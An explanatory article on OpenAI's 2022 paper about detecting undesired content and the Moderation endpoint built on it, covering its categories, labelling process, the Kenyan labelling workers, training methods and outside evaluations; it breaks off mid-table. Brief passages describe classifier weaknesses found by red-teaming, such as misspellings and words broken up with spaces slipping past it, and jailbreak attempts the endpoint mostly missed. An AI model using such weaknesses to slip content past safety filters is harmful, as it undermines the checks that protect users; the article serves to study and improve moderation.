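# OpenAI's 2022 paper on detecting undesired content, and the moderation API built on it

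## The paper, its content categories and how people labelled the text

Websites, games and chatbots handle far more text than people can read, so the companies behind them use software to find passages that may be sexual, hateful or violent. On 10 August 2022, a few months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI launched a service of this kind called the Moderation endpoint. A developer sends it a piece of text and gets back a score for each of several kinds of harmful content. The same month, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) released a paper on the model behind the service, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. (The final version appeared in 2023 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence.) The paper explains how they defined the categories, collected and labelled examples, and trained and tested the model. They call text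 in any of the harmful categories "undesired content".

The same eight people wrote the announcement on OpenAI's website, *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). It offered developers free use of the endpoint to check text produced by OpenAI's models. The group also released a public test set so that other researchers could measure the classifier or test their own. The set contains web text from the Common Crawl archive and some model-written text, all labelled with the paper's categories. It contains no customer data.

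The endpoint replaced an older content filter. It returns scores but does not block text itself, and the developer decides what to do with the scores. However, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI improves its AI-powered content filter and makes it free to use* (2022), which covered the launch as an upgrade, said the tool would "weed out and block" prohibited text. SiliconANGLE also reported a fee for checking text from other sources, a use that the current version of OpenAI's post rules out.

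The paper's eight authors are Todor Markov, Chong Zhang, Sandhini Agarwal, Tyna Eloundou, Teddy Lee, Steven Adler, Angela Jiang and Lilian Weng. Markov is listed first, but Zhang and Weng are credited as equal contributors, and Weng is the corresponding author in the conference version. By April 2025 Markov was a researcher at Anthropic. In a declaration accompanying a brief by twelve former OpenAI employees, including Adler, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Markov called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about non-disparagement agreements, as Goldman reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (2025). OpenAI did not comment directly on that charge. The court later refused to accept the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues, according to the forum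 post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*.

### Measuring a classifier when the target is rare

A classifier is a model that assigns inputs to categories. OpenAI's classifier gives each piece of text a score between 0 and 1 for every category, and someone must choose the threshold above which text is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more undesired content but also flags more harmless text.

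Recall is the share of undesired items that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are undesired. The false positive rate, which is easy to confuse with precision, is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags.

When content is rare, a classifier with high recall and a low false positive rate can still have low precision. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, which is 400 cases per million prompts. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch 360 of those cases, but it would also flag 9,996 of the other 999,600 prompts. Only 360 of its 10,356 flags would be correct, a precision of about 3.5%, or roughly 28 false alarms for every real case.

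To reach even 50% precision at the same recall, this classifier would have to cut its false positive rate to about 0.036%, or one harmless prompt in 2,800. The exact figure depends on the base rate, and the paper gives two. In a later experiment, self-harm made up 0.09% of random samples from production traffic, the real text that users and developers send through OpenAI's service. At that rate, the precision in the example would rise only to about 7.5%.

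The F1 score, one of two summary measures that recur in this literature, is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), or 2PR / (P + R). For the imaginary classifier, with 3.5% precision and 90% recall, F1 is about 0.07, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.47. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 score through recall alone.

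F1 measures a classifier at a single threshold. To judge it across all thresholds, researchers lower the threshold step by step, plot precision against recall at each step, and take the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A perfect classifier gets 1, and one that scores text at random gets roughly the base rate, which is 0.0004 for self-harm in the example but 0.5 on a test set where half the items are undesired. An AUPRC of 0.6 can therefore be a strong result on a dataset where undesired text is rare and a weak one where it is common.

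### Five categories and their grades

All of these measures depend on someone having already decided which items are undesired. There was no agreed list of undesired content, so Markov and colleagues wrote their own, with five top-level categories. Three have numbered grades of severity, and grade 0 is for text that touches on the subject but isn't undesired.

| Category | Undesired | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
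| Sexual (S) | S3: sexual content involving minors. S2: sexual acts that could be illegal in real life. S1: erotic content without illegal acts | S0: non-erotic or contextual material, such as medical or sex-education text |
| Hateful (H) | H2: threats or calls for violence against a group. H1: derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements | H0.a: neutral mention of a group's identity. H0.b: hate speech in context, such as a quotation with commentary |
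| Violence (V) | V2: extremely graphic violence. V1: threats of violence or support for it | V0: neutral depiction of violence in context |
| Self-harm (SH) | Graphic description of self-harm, or support for it | No separate grade |
| Harassment (HR) | Text that may torment or annoy real individuals, or make harassment more likely | No separate grade |

The model has eight outputs, one for each of the five categories and one each for S3, H2 and V2, the most severe grades of the three graded categories. The middle grades count only towards their parent category, so a high sexual score with a low S3 score does not show whether the text is ordinary erotica (S1) or depicts an illegal act between adults (S2). A text can trigger several outputs at once. OpenAI held harassment back for further work at launch, so the announcement mentions only the other four categories. The list has since grown to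 thirteen categories, although OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still refers readers to the 2022 paper for details of data and annotation.

The grades exist partly because some harms are more serious than others. A call to kill all members of a group can have different consequences from a claim that they are dishonest, and a single "hateful" label would not distinguish the two. According to the paper, much earlier work lacked such grades.

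The other reason for the subcategories is to help labellers agree. Two people asked whether a page from a sex-education leaflet is "sexual content" may well disagree, since in one sense it is. S0 gives them both a category for it. Similarly, a newspaper article that quotes a racist speech in order to criticise it belongs under H0.b. Labellers can choose the description that fits instead of deciding how offensive the whole text feels. Markov and colleagues say that the subcategories greatly reduced disagreement and the number of corner cases. That is plausible, but they publish no disagreement rates with and without the subcategories, so the size of the effect is unknown.

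Grades don't make up for missing context. Markov and colleagues label the sentence "I will kill you" as violence, but concede that it may be perfectly acceptable in fiction. If a novelist submits a full chapter, a labeller can see that a character is making the threat. If an application submits only that line, neither a labeller nor the classifier can tell it from a threat to a real person. What counts as undesired also varies with the users and the region. The S2 grade follows American law most closely, and Markov and colleagues acknowledge that much of their data comes from a US-centric context. They advise anyone who reuses the categories to examine them critically first.

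### From written instructions to a usable label

OpenAI employed outside annotators to label text under the scheme and used its own staff as auditors. The process began with written instructions, in which the researchers tried to make the categories as mutually exclusive as possible. They did this because vague instructions lead annotators to rely on personal judgement, and the resulting inconsistent labels make it harder to train the model.

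Because the first draft of the instructions could not cover every case, the team held regular calibration sessions to review ambiguous cases and items on which an annotator and an internal auditor had disagreed. They then used the results to sharpen the definitions in the instructions and add examples. The aim was for annotators to agree with one another and with the researchers.

OpenAI then had to audit the labels to check whether they were good enough. When undesired content is rare, it is nearly useless to have an auditor relabel randomly drawn items and count how often auditor and annotator agree. In the paper's random samples of production traffic, 96.57% of the texts were safe in every category, and only 0.09% involved self-harm. An annotator who marked everything "safe" without reading it would find none of the self-harm, but would still agree with a careful auditor on 99.91% of the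 self-harm decisions.

Markov and colleagues audit a different selection. For each category, they randomly draw 10 items that annotators labelled undesired and 10 that the current model gives a probability above 50% of being undesired. The first 10 show where annotators wrongly labelled text as undesired, and the second 10 give some idea of what they missed. The team treats the auditor's labels as correct and computes the annotators' F1 score for each category.

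As an invented example, suppose the auditor confirms 8 of the 10 items that annotators labelled undesired. Of the 10 items the model suspected, the auditor finds 9 undesired, and annotators had caught 6 of those. The annotators then have 14 correct flags, 2 false alarms and 3 misses, which gives a precision of 14/16, a recall of 14/17 and an F1 of about 0.85. The annotator who marks everything safe, and who looked nearly perfect earlier, now scores zero. Scoring each category separately also shows the team which rules to teach again, such as those for harassment if annotators score well on hate but badly on harassment.

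The audit uses only twenty items per category, so one or two hard cases can shift the score noticeably. The recall half also depends on the model. If annotators and the model both miss some kind of undesired text, such as a new slang term, it enters neither group of ten and the audit cannot find it.

A further check looks for wrong labels already in the training data. A model that has trained on an item with a wrong label may simply have learned the mistake, so asking it about that item proves little. The team gets around this as follows:

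1. They split the training set into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Each model scores the half that it has not seen.
3. Wherever the prediction contradicts the existing label, they flag the item.
4. Auditors examine a random portion of the flagged items.
5. If more than 30% of that portion turn out to have wrong labels, annotators label all the flagged items again.

The 30% rule limits unnecessary relabelling. A contradiction may come from a wrong label or a model error, and when most come from model errors, relabelling every contradicted item would waste the annotators' time. The method works best on scattered mistakes. If annotators have misread a rule in the same way throughout, both halves of the data contain the same error, both models learn it, and few contradictions appear. The calibration sessions are a better defence against such errors. Markov and colleagues do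 not report how many items the check flagged or how many labels it changed, so its contribution to the finished model is hard to judge.

The labelling procedure pushes annotators towards one answer, ultimately that of OpenAI's auditors, yet people disagree about hate speech partly because they have different experience of it. Markov and colleagues raise this tension themselves, citing 2016 work by Waseem in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers, with agreement of just 14%. When the majority settles such cases, the people whom the speech targets can be overruled. The paper also cites research by Davani and colleagues, who kept annotators' separate judgements instead of merging them and got equal or better performance. OpenAI chose consistency, which gives cleaner training data and scores that developers can interpret. But a score near 1 then means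 that the text fits OpenAI's rules for the category, not necessarily that the people it targets would call it hateful.

### The workers in Kenya

Markov and colleagues disclose little about the annotators. They say these "external annotators" came through "data vendors", which they don't name. Counsellors vetted the workers and told them of the risks before they agreed to take part. The vendors offered mental-health support, and anyone could opt out at any time. Markov and colleagues also thank the data workers and write that the project would not have been possible without them.

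Five months after the launch, a TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), gave a much harsher picture of labelling work for OpenAI. It drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four workers. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text snippets to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya. Some of the snippets described child sexual abuse, murder, torture or self-harm in graphic detail. Around three dozen people worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, under three contracts worth about $200,000.

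OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52. Three of the workers said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. All four described lasting mental scars and said counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful.

Sama disputed much of this. A spokesperson said that workers labelled 70 passages a shift and earned $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also had to cover overheads and other staff. The spokesperson also said individual therapy was available at any time. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health care. It said it had understood that workers could have one-to-one counselling and could refuse any task without penalty.

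The documents show that in early March 2022 a Sama worker read an explicit story in which a character's consent was ambiguous, and asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. Perrigo found no record of a reply. Calibration sessions are meant to settle cases like this.

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Within weeks Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months ahead of schedule. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories to its instructions after the work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said that it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Workers told Perrigo that managers had instead attributed the cancellation to TIME's report that February on Sama's moderation work for Facebook. The last batch of labelled data reached OpenAI in March.

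The dispute continued in July 2023, when former workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate both companies, alleging exploitation and underpayment (Musau, *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*, 2023). OpenAI conceded that the work had been "challenging", according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*.

It seems likely that some of the Sama labels helped to train the classifier in the 2022 paper, but neither the paper nor OpenAI's statement to Perrigo establishes this. OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that the Kenyan workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT. The dates fit, and the three teams' subjects correspond to three of the paper's five categories. The billing papers for the image pilot also use graded codes such as V3 and C4, which are similar in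 style to the paper's V2 and S3, though not identical. However, OpenAI does not disclose its vendors, the paper refers to them in the plural, and in the statement Perrigo reports, OpenAI did not identify the tool as the Moderation endpoint.

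## How the training examples were found, written and corrected

OpenAI had no ready supply of suitable text to label. Public datasets of abusive language mostly hold short passages from sites such as Wikipedia and Twitter. Production texts are usually much longer and contain few-shot prompts, in which a user gives the model several worked examples before the request. Markov and colleagues found that models trained directly on public datasets did badly on production text. Labelling random production text would have been slow. They measured a self-harm rate of 0.09%, so people would have had to read about 1,100 texts to find one case.

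The team relied mainly on active learning, in which the current model helps choose the texts that people label next. They also filled in templates by hand, had a language model write examples, and used a training method that draws on unlabelled production text.

### How the classifier helps to choose its training data

Each round begins with a large random sample of production text in which OpenAI masks personal data. (According to Markov and colleagues, the company obtains consent from the customers whose data it uses in this way, and they can opt out.) The current model scores every text for every category. Three selections then run in parallel:

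- One picks texts at random, so that part of the training data still looks like ordinary traffic.
- One picks at random among texts that score above a threshold in a category, which are probably undesired.
- One picks the texts whose score in a category is nearest to 0.5, where the model is least certain.

The team pools these picks and reweights them using metadata attached to each text. They don't disclose which metadata, but suppose it is the application that sent the text, and that one application accounts for 10,000 texts and another for 100. Random sampling would draw 100 texts from the first for every one from the second. The team instead makes each group's weight proportional to the square root of its size, which reduces the ratio to 10 to 1. Large sources still supply most of the data, but small ones are better represented. Annotators label the chosen texts, the team retrains the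 model, and the next round begins. Over time, the team also changes the balance between the three selections, depending on which categories most need improvement.

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, had already tried picking items with scores near 0.5. They used about 319,000 newswire headlines and ten topics, each of which appeared in 0.07% to 0.49% of the headlines. A classifier trained on 999 headlines, nearly all chosen this way, usually did about as well as one trained on the whole collection, or better. On headlines about bonds, it reached an F1 of 0.636, compared with 0.541 when the highest-scoring headlines were chosen and 0.509 when the whole collection was used. High-scoring headlines tend to repeat what the classifier can already recognise, and choosing uncertain ones worked better on all ten topics, though by less on the rarer ones.

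Both kinds of selection depend on the model's own scores. If the model gives a new kind of undesired text a score near zero, only random selection can bring it to a labeller, and that will happen rarely. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, describe a way around this at Google, where offensive pairings of adverts and search queries are also very rare. They link adverts that have similar images and landing pages, then spread the label "offensive" from known cases to their neighbours. An advert can therefore be reviewed because it resembles an offensive one, whatever score the classifier gives it.

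### Active selection against random selection

Markov and colleagues tested their active selection strategy by running the same training procedure once with it and once with random selection. Each run started from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds they trained a model, tested it on about 5,500 production texts kept for validation, and used it to score 500,000 production texts. They then chose about 2,000 of the scored texts to label and add to the training set.

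About 40% of the actively chosen texts were undesired in at least one category, against 3.4% of the random ones. Sexual content made up 25.53% of the actively chosen texts and 1.49% of the random ones, a 17.1-fold difference. Across the model's eight outputs, the difference ranged from 10.1-fold for sexual content involving minors to 22.3-fold for hateful threats. Some of this difference is expected, since one of the selection methods targets high-scoring text. More importantly, after three rounds, active selection had improved the models' performance more than random selection had in every category.

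The multiplier of 22.3 for hateful threats is based on very few cases. Such threats made up 0.03% of the random picks. One case among 2,000 would be 0.05%, so the figure presumably pools all three rounds, which makes about two texts out of 6,000. With three texts the multiplier would have been about 13, and with one it would have been about 40. The multiplier for sexual content is much more reliable because it is based on about 90 random picks.

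The validation set may also have too few examples of rare categories for a stable AUPRC. A random draw of 5,500 production texts would contain about five cases of self-harm and one or two hateful threats. Markov and colleagues do not report how they drew the set, so it may have contained more. In their introduction, they say active learning improved performance on rare categories by up to ten times, but a score near zero can rise tenfold and still be low. With only one run per strategy, there is also no way to tell how much the results vary by chance.

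The experiment also tests the three selections only together, so we can't tell whether the high-scoring texts or the uncertain ones contributed most, or whether one of the selections could have been dropped. Markov and colleagues call their strategy "quite simple" and did not try diversity sampling, which picks texts that differ from one another, because their computing power was limited.

Outside studies suggest that active selection helps more when the target is rarer. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, built pools of 20,000 already labelled Wikipedia comments or tweets, of which 50%, 10% or 5% were abusive. Active selection helped more in the pools with less abuse, because it kept finding abusive examples and brought the training set closer to an even balance. On the Wikipedia pool with 5% abuse, a small pretrained model reached an F1 of 0.855 with at most 2,000 labelled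 comments, against 0.807 when it trained on all 20,000. The gain over random selection was smaller, at two to four points of F1 on the pools with less abuse. Self-harm made up less than 0.1% of OpenAI's traffic, so it was much rarer than abuse was in any of these pools.

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, tested four active learning strategies on German TikTok comments, looking for hostility towards immigrants, and found that none reliably beat random selection. They had first used a language model to discard every comment that was not about immigration. That cut about 278,000 comments to 25,974, of which roughly a fifth were hostile. They point out that the filter had already removed much of the irrelevant text, and that the result may not hold for unfiltered pools.

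Markov and colleagues call active learning "a necessity". That seems about right for unfiltered traffic in 2022, at least in the sense that some cheap way of finding rare text was necessary. That method could use something other than the classifier's own scores, such as the language-model filter in the TikTok study, which cost $6.14.

### Synthetic text

Active learning needs a first model to do the scoring, but Markov and colleagues had trouble finding public datasets on self-harm or extremely graphic violence to train one. They therefore had GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, write some examples, using prompt templates with slots that they filled at random. One self-harm template specified the narrator, the narrator's age, the time of the event, the kind of text and the standard of writing. It also required an unrelated word, such as "camera", and banned the phrase "self-harm". The random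 details make the texts more varied, and the ban presumably keeps the classifier from relying on one obvious phrase. People labelled the output, and the team used it to build the first model and to train the annotators.

Some subcategories still had too few examples after several rounds of active learning. For these, the team put existing undesired texts into the prompt and asked for similar ones. People again labelled the results, and the team inspected them by hand to avoid amplifying bias. Markov and colleagues report a "nontrivial" improvement from this but give no figure.

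The team wrote a third kind of synthetic text to reduce counterfactual bias, where the score changes when only the group named in a sentence changes. Earlier versions of the model confidently classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. The team took sentence patterns that the model tended to classify as hateful, such as "[subject] is selfish", and filled the slot either with a group, which makes the sentence hateful, or with an object such as "black blanket", which makes it harmless. Markov and colleagues believe this contrast taught the model that neither a negative adjective nor the name of a group is hateful by itself. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the average AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551.

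The first half of that explanation fits their examples better than the second. In the pattern they describe, the adjective appears in both hateful and harmless sentences, so a model cannot classify them by the adjective alone. But a group appears only in the hateful ones, so a model could get every such sentence right by treating any mention of a group as hateful, which is the fault the team wanted to remove. Other training data, with neutral mentions of groups, would have to correct for this. AUPRC does not measure bias, and the paper contains no before-and-after figure that does. Markov and colleagues concede that they could not eliminate the problem, and that the word "gay" could still raise the hate score and "her" the sexual score. Outside researchers have since tested the classifier for bias.

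The team also tried adding synthetic text that people hadn't labelled. They generated twice as many examples as their labelled training set contained, and labelled each one by assuming it was what the prompt had asked for. Adding this data made the model worse. Earlier studies had found that such data helped, but many of them started with only a handful of labels, whereas OpenAI already had a large and carefully labelled set. Markov and colleagues suspect that wrong labels in the synthetic data caused the decline.

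OpenAI labelled each synthetic example by what it had asked GPT-3 to write, without checking that the output matched, so the lesson doesn't extend to all machine-made labels. More recent systems have a strong model read real text and label what is there. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 24,774 comments, for $28, and trained four small classifiers on them. Three of the four beat versions trained on 3,800 human labels that cost $316. With fewer machine labels, much of the benefit came from asking two separate questions: whether a comment refers to immigrants, and whether it portrays them negatively. However, the classifiers trained on machine labels were more confident when they were wrong, which makes it harder to pick out doubtful cases for human review.

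Kumar and colleagues went further and trained Google's small production model only on labels from a larger Gemini model. In a live test, the small model cut offensive pairings shown to users by more than 80% compared with the old classifier, at the same false positive rate, although the test relied on another Gemini model's judgments.

### Input reduction and internal testing

A classifier can label text correctly for the wrong reason. OpenAI's sometimes marked the phrase "all immigrants." on its own as hateful, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were undesired. To search for such cases, Markov and colleagues used input reduction, in which a program removes pieces of a training text one after another for as long as the model's score stays at 0.8 or above. The remaining text is enough on its own to produce a score that high.

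On average, this cut the texts from 722.3 characters to 15.9. The team checked the leftover words against other companies' moderation tools and keyword lists, and inferred that about 97% were unsafe. They reviewed the remaining 3% by hand. In some of these, punctuation contributed to the score. Others were nearly as long as the original, which suggested that the model had memorised the text. The model also handled misspellings and words deliberately broken up with spaces poorly.

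The 97% is a much better result than input reduction gave in the paper that introduced it, *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018). That paper tested models that answered questions or judged whether one sentence followed from another. Often only one or two words remained, and they made no sense to people. One model kept its correct answer, with higher confidence than before, when the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did". Moderation is an easier test, since a single slur may be a good reason to flag a text.

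Still, the check can miss a model that ignores context. If 16 characters out of 722 can keep the score above 0.8, the score may depend little on the rest of the text, including any words that show the slur is part of a quotation. One of the harmless training examples warns that people who threaten to kill immigrants will go to jail. A model that reacts to "kill all immigrants" would wrongly flag this example, but the check would not catch the error because it would count those words as unsafe. The other tools and the keyword lists may also share the classifier's biases.

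Before each release, OpenAI staff also looked for weaknesses by hand, which is known as red-teaming. They found that a "#" raised the hate score, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. The word "black" raised the scores for hate and violence even in a sentence about disliking black cats. The team responded by adding more synthetic examples and changing the mix of sources. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that this testing does not scale, and they planned a more regular process with better tools for the testers.

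### Domain-adversarial training

Labelled public text was plentiful and unlabelled production text even more so. Domain-adversarial training tries to use both, by pushing the model to represent the two kinds of text alike, so that what it learns from labelled public text carries over to production. The team's objective is:

min over θ_z, θ_c of [ L_c + λ · max over θ_d of L_d ]

The model has three parts. The feature extractor f_z, with parameters θ_z, turns a text x into a list of numbers, its representation. The classifier f_c, with parameters θ_c, turns the representation into category predictions, and L_c is the usual penalty for getting labelled examples wrong. The critic f_d, with parameters θ_d, turns the representation into a single number. Its loss L_d is the gap between the critic's average on public text and its average on production text:

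L_d = | average of f_d(f_z(x)) over public text − average of f_d(f_z(x)) over production text |

Training adjusts the critic to make this gap as wide as possible, and adjusts the feature extractor to narrow it while keeping the classifier accurate. If the critic can no longer separate the averages, the classifier is receiving similar features for both kinds of text. The weight λ sets how much the gap counts relative to accuracy. The team chose 0.01, so a gap of 0.4 would add only 0.004 to the total loss. Training the critic requires knowing where each text came from but not whether it is undesired, so unlabelled production text is enough.

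The critic could widen the gap by multiplying its outputs, so the method requires that the critic's output change only gradually as the representation changes. Under that condition, the largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points in one collection would have to move to match the other. OpenAI followed the approach in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017), which explains its advantage over older methods that trained a classifier to guess the source of each text. Once that classifier guessed perfectly, it gave the feature extractor almost no signal about how to improve, whereas the Wasserstein distance still provides one.

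OpenAI followed Shen and colleagues' method, except that it limited steep changes in the critic's output by clipping the critic's parameters to between −0.01 and 0.01. Shen and colleagues preferred to penalise steep changes directly, because clipping can waste the critic's capacity and make training signals vanish or explode. OpenAI still found its version more stable than the older approach.

### What each source of data added

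OpenAI tested adversarial training on three training sets. The first had about 90,000 labelled public examples, the second added 69,000 synthetic ones, and the third added 60,000 labelled production texts. Adversarial training also used 100,000 unlabelled production texts. The table gives AUPRC on the production validation set, averaged over three runs, with ordinary training ("base") and adversarial training ("adv.").

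| Output | Public, base | Public, adv. | + synthetic, base | + synthetic, adv. | + production, base | + production, adv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| Hateful | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.531 | 0.640 | 0.633 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.369 | 0.326 | 0.356 | 0.453 | 0.482 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.296 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
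| Sexual, minors (S3) | 0.592 | 0.759 | 0.779 | 0.777 | 0.911 | 0.936 |
| Hateful threats (H2) | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| Graphic violence (V2) | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.093 | 0.507 | 0.443 | 0.533 |

With ordinary training, labelled production text made the biggest difference, adding more to the score than synthetic examples for seven of the eight outputs. The exception was sexual content involving minors, where synthetic text added 0.187 and production text 0.132. For hate, the synthetic examples added 0.134 and the production texts another 0.292, although there were fewer of them. For self-harm, the gains were 0.023 and 0.535. For graphic violence, synthetic text lowered the score from 0.165 to 0.093. The team always added production text last and did not test it without the synthetic examples, so the table does not show whether the synthetic examples still helped once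 production text was included.

When the only labels were on public text, adversarial training improved every output. The self-harm score rose from 0.063 to 0.281, a large gain that required no extra labelling. It came at the stage when a better model would most help active learning choose texts. With the full mix of training data, the self-harm score rose only from 0.621 to 0.632, while the scores for sexual content, hate and violence fell slightly. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, and Markov and colleagues do not report how much the three runs varied.

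Combining the remedies could also make results worse. When the training data included synthetic examples, adversarial training cut the hate score from 0.551 to 0.476, below the 0.491 it reached on public data alone. Markov and colleagues suspect that the model could not find one representation that worked very well for both public and production text. Adversarial training kept a sizeable advantage only on graphic violence, which was still the weakest output under ordinary training on the full mix. It scored 0.533 there, against 0.443 for ordinary training.

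## The model, its scores and what outside tests found

The classifier is a small GPT model with a new output stage. A GPT normally ends in a layer that turns its internal representation of a text into a score for every possible next word. Markov and colleagues took a GPT already trained on a large body of text and replaced that layer with eight small networks, called heads. Each head passes the representation through 256 hidden units and produces a single number. The team then trained the model with up to three passes through the labelled examples.

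The alternative was one deeper network with eight outputs. Markov and colleagues found that separate heads interfered with each other less and needed fewer parameters. They give no figures for this and don't explain the interference, but one possible cause is that every category in a shared network uses the same hidden units. Sexual content was about 14 times as common as self-harm among the actively chosen texts, so training would mostly adjust those units to suit sexual content, sometimes making the network worse at detecting self-harm. With separate heads, only the self-harm labels adjust the self-harm head. All eight heads still share the GPT beneath them, so some interference may remain.

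Nothing in the published design ties the score for a severe subcategory to the score for its parent category. A text could therefore score higher for hateful threats than for hate, although every hateful threat is hateful. A developer who checks only the parent score might miss such a text.

OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the model. The paper calls the model a transformer decoder when describing its architecture, but a transformer encoder in the passage on domain-adversarial training. A decoder represents each word using only the words before it, while an encoder also uses the words after it. GPT models are decoders, so "encoder" may be a slip or may refer to a different model used in those experiments.

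### OpenAI's own scores

OpenAI withheld its test set of production traffic for privacy and legal reasons, so the main published scores come from public text. Markov and colleagues compared their model with Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates online comments for toxicity. The table gives AUPRC on OpenAI's own test data. The last column shows scores for omni-moderation, the GPT-4o-based model that has served the endpoint since September 2024. Those scores come from the document for developers that OpenAI published in June 2026.

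| Category | Perspective, 2022 | OpenAI, 2022 | Omni-moderation, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.871 (rough match) | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Hateful | 0.691 | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Violence | 0.520 | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Harassment | 0.390 (rough match) | 0.619 | 0.832 |
| Self-harm | – | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Sexual, minors | – | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Hateful threats | – | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Graphic violence | – | 0.606 | 0.822 |

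On test data that OpenAI had labelled by its own rules, the 2022 model beat Perspective in every comparison in the table. On Jigsaw's dataset of toxic comments, OpenAI's model was slightly ahead on hate against identity groups (0.689 against 0.664), but it lost on insults (0.855 against 0.881), obscenity (0.835 against 0.950), threats (0.614 against 0.749) and general toxicity (0.930 against 0.977). It lost on these four even though its training data included half of Jigsaw's.

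Much of this depends on how well the categories match. A labeller looking for obscenity may mark a comment that calls a plan "a load of crap", but OpenAI has no category for swearing, so its model should give the comment low scores. On Jigsaw's data, that would count as a miss. Markov and colleagues mark several of the comparisons as unfair for this reason.

The most informative results probably come from two outside hate-speech datasets that OpenAI had not trained on. The model scored 0.905 against Perspective's 0.875 on posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, and 0.647 against 0.596 on tweets. It led on both, but by much less than on OpenAI's own data.

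The results of later comparisons also depend heavily on the dataset. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025), the SafePhi model reached an F1 of 0.89 on a combined dataset, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's moderator. On a separate hate-speech dataset, OpenAI's moderator scored 0.65 and SafePhi 0.53.

Tests on public text may also overstate how well the 2022 model performs on production text. In the team's experiments with different training sets, AUPRC for harassment never exceeded 0.482 on production text, compared with 0.619 on the public text. However, AUPRC tends to fall when undesired text is rarer, so the gap doesn't prove that production text is harder to classify.

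Omni-moderation appears to be much better than the 2022 model at detecting harassment and violence, and no better at detecting hate, though the two columns of scores may come from different tests. OpenAI links to the 2022 public test set but also reports scores for two categories of advice on how to commit crimes, "illicit" (0.747) and violent illicit (0.725), that the 2022 scheme lacked. OpenAI must therefore have added labels, texts or both.

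The definitions have changed too. Violence now covers any content that depicts death, violence or injury, but the 2022 rules treated neutral depictions as harmless. If OpenAI relabelled the data to match, more texts would count as violent, and that alone could raise AUPRC. OpenAI published the scores in 2026, but they date from the model's release in September 2024. They are lowest for threatening harassment (0.637) and instructions for self-harm (0.673), neither of which was a separate output in 2022.

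### Tests by outside researchers

OpenAI built the endpoint partly to check text from its language models, so real conversations with a chatbot are a natural test. *TOXICCHAT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses queries that people sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. Four researchers used Perspective to set aside queries that were very unlikely to be toxic, then labelled the rest. The dataset has 10,166 queries, about 7% of them toxic.

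On the human-labelled part of the test half, OpenAI's endpoint had a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7%. For every 100 toxic queries, it would catch about 12 and wrongly flag about two harmless ones. Perspective missed even more, with 90.9% precision and 2.7% recall. A small language model that Lin and colleagues trained on the other half of their data found far more of the toxic queries, with 75.9% precision and 68.7% recall.

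The mismatch of categories also affects this result. Lin and colleagues used a general definition of offensive language, and they counted as toxic any attempt to trick the chatbot into writing something toxic, even when the query looked harmless. OpenAI had no category for such tricks in 2023, and the endpoint caught 10.5% of them. But these attempts made up only 1.75% of the dataset, about a quarter of the toxic queries, so they can't account for most of the misses.

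A larger test, this time of hate speech, is by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*. They sent more than five million queries to five commercial services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. They balanced each dataset between hateful and harmless text. OpenAI's service was among the better ones, but its errors varied widely:

| Dataset | Harmless text wrongly flagged | Hateful text missed |
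|---|---|---|
| SBIC (posts with implied stereotypes) | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Civil Comments (longer reader comments) | 17.1% | 25.6% |
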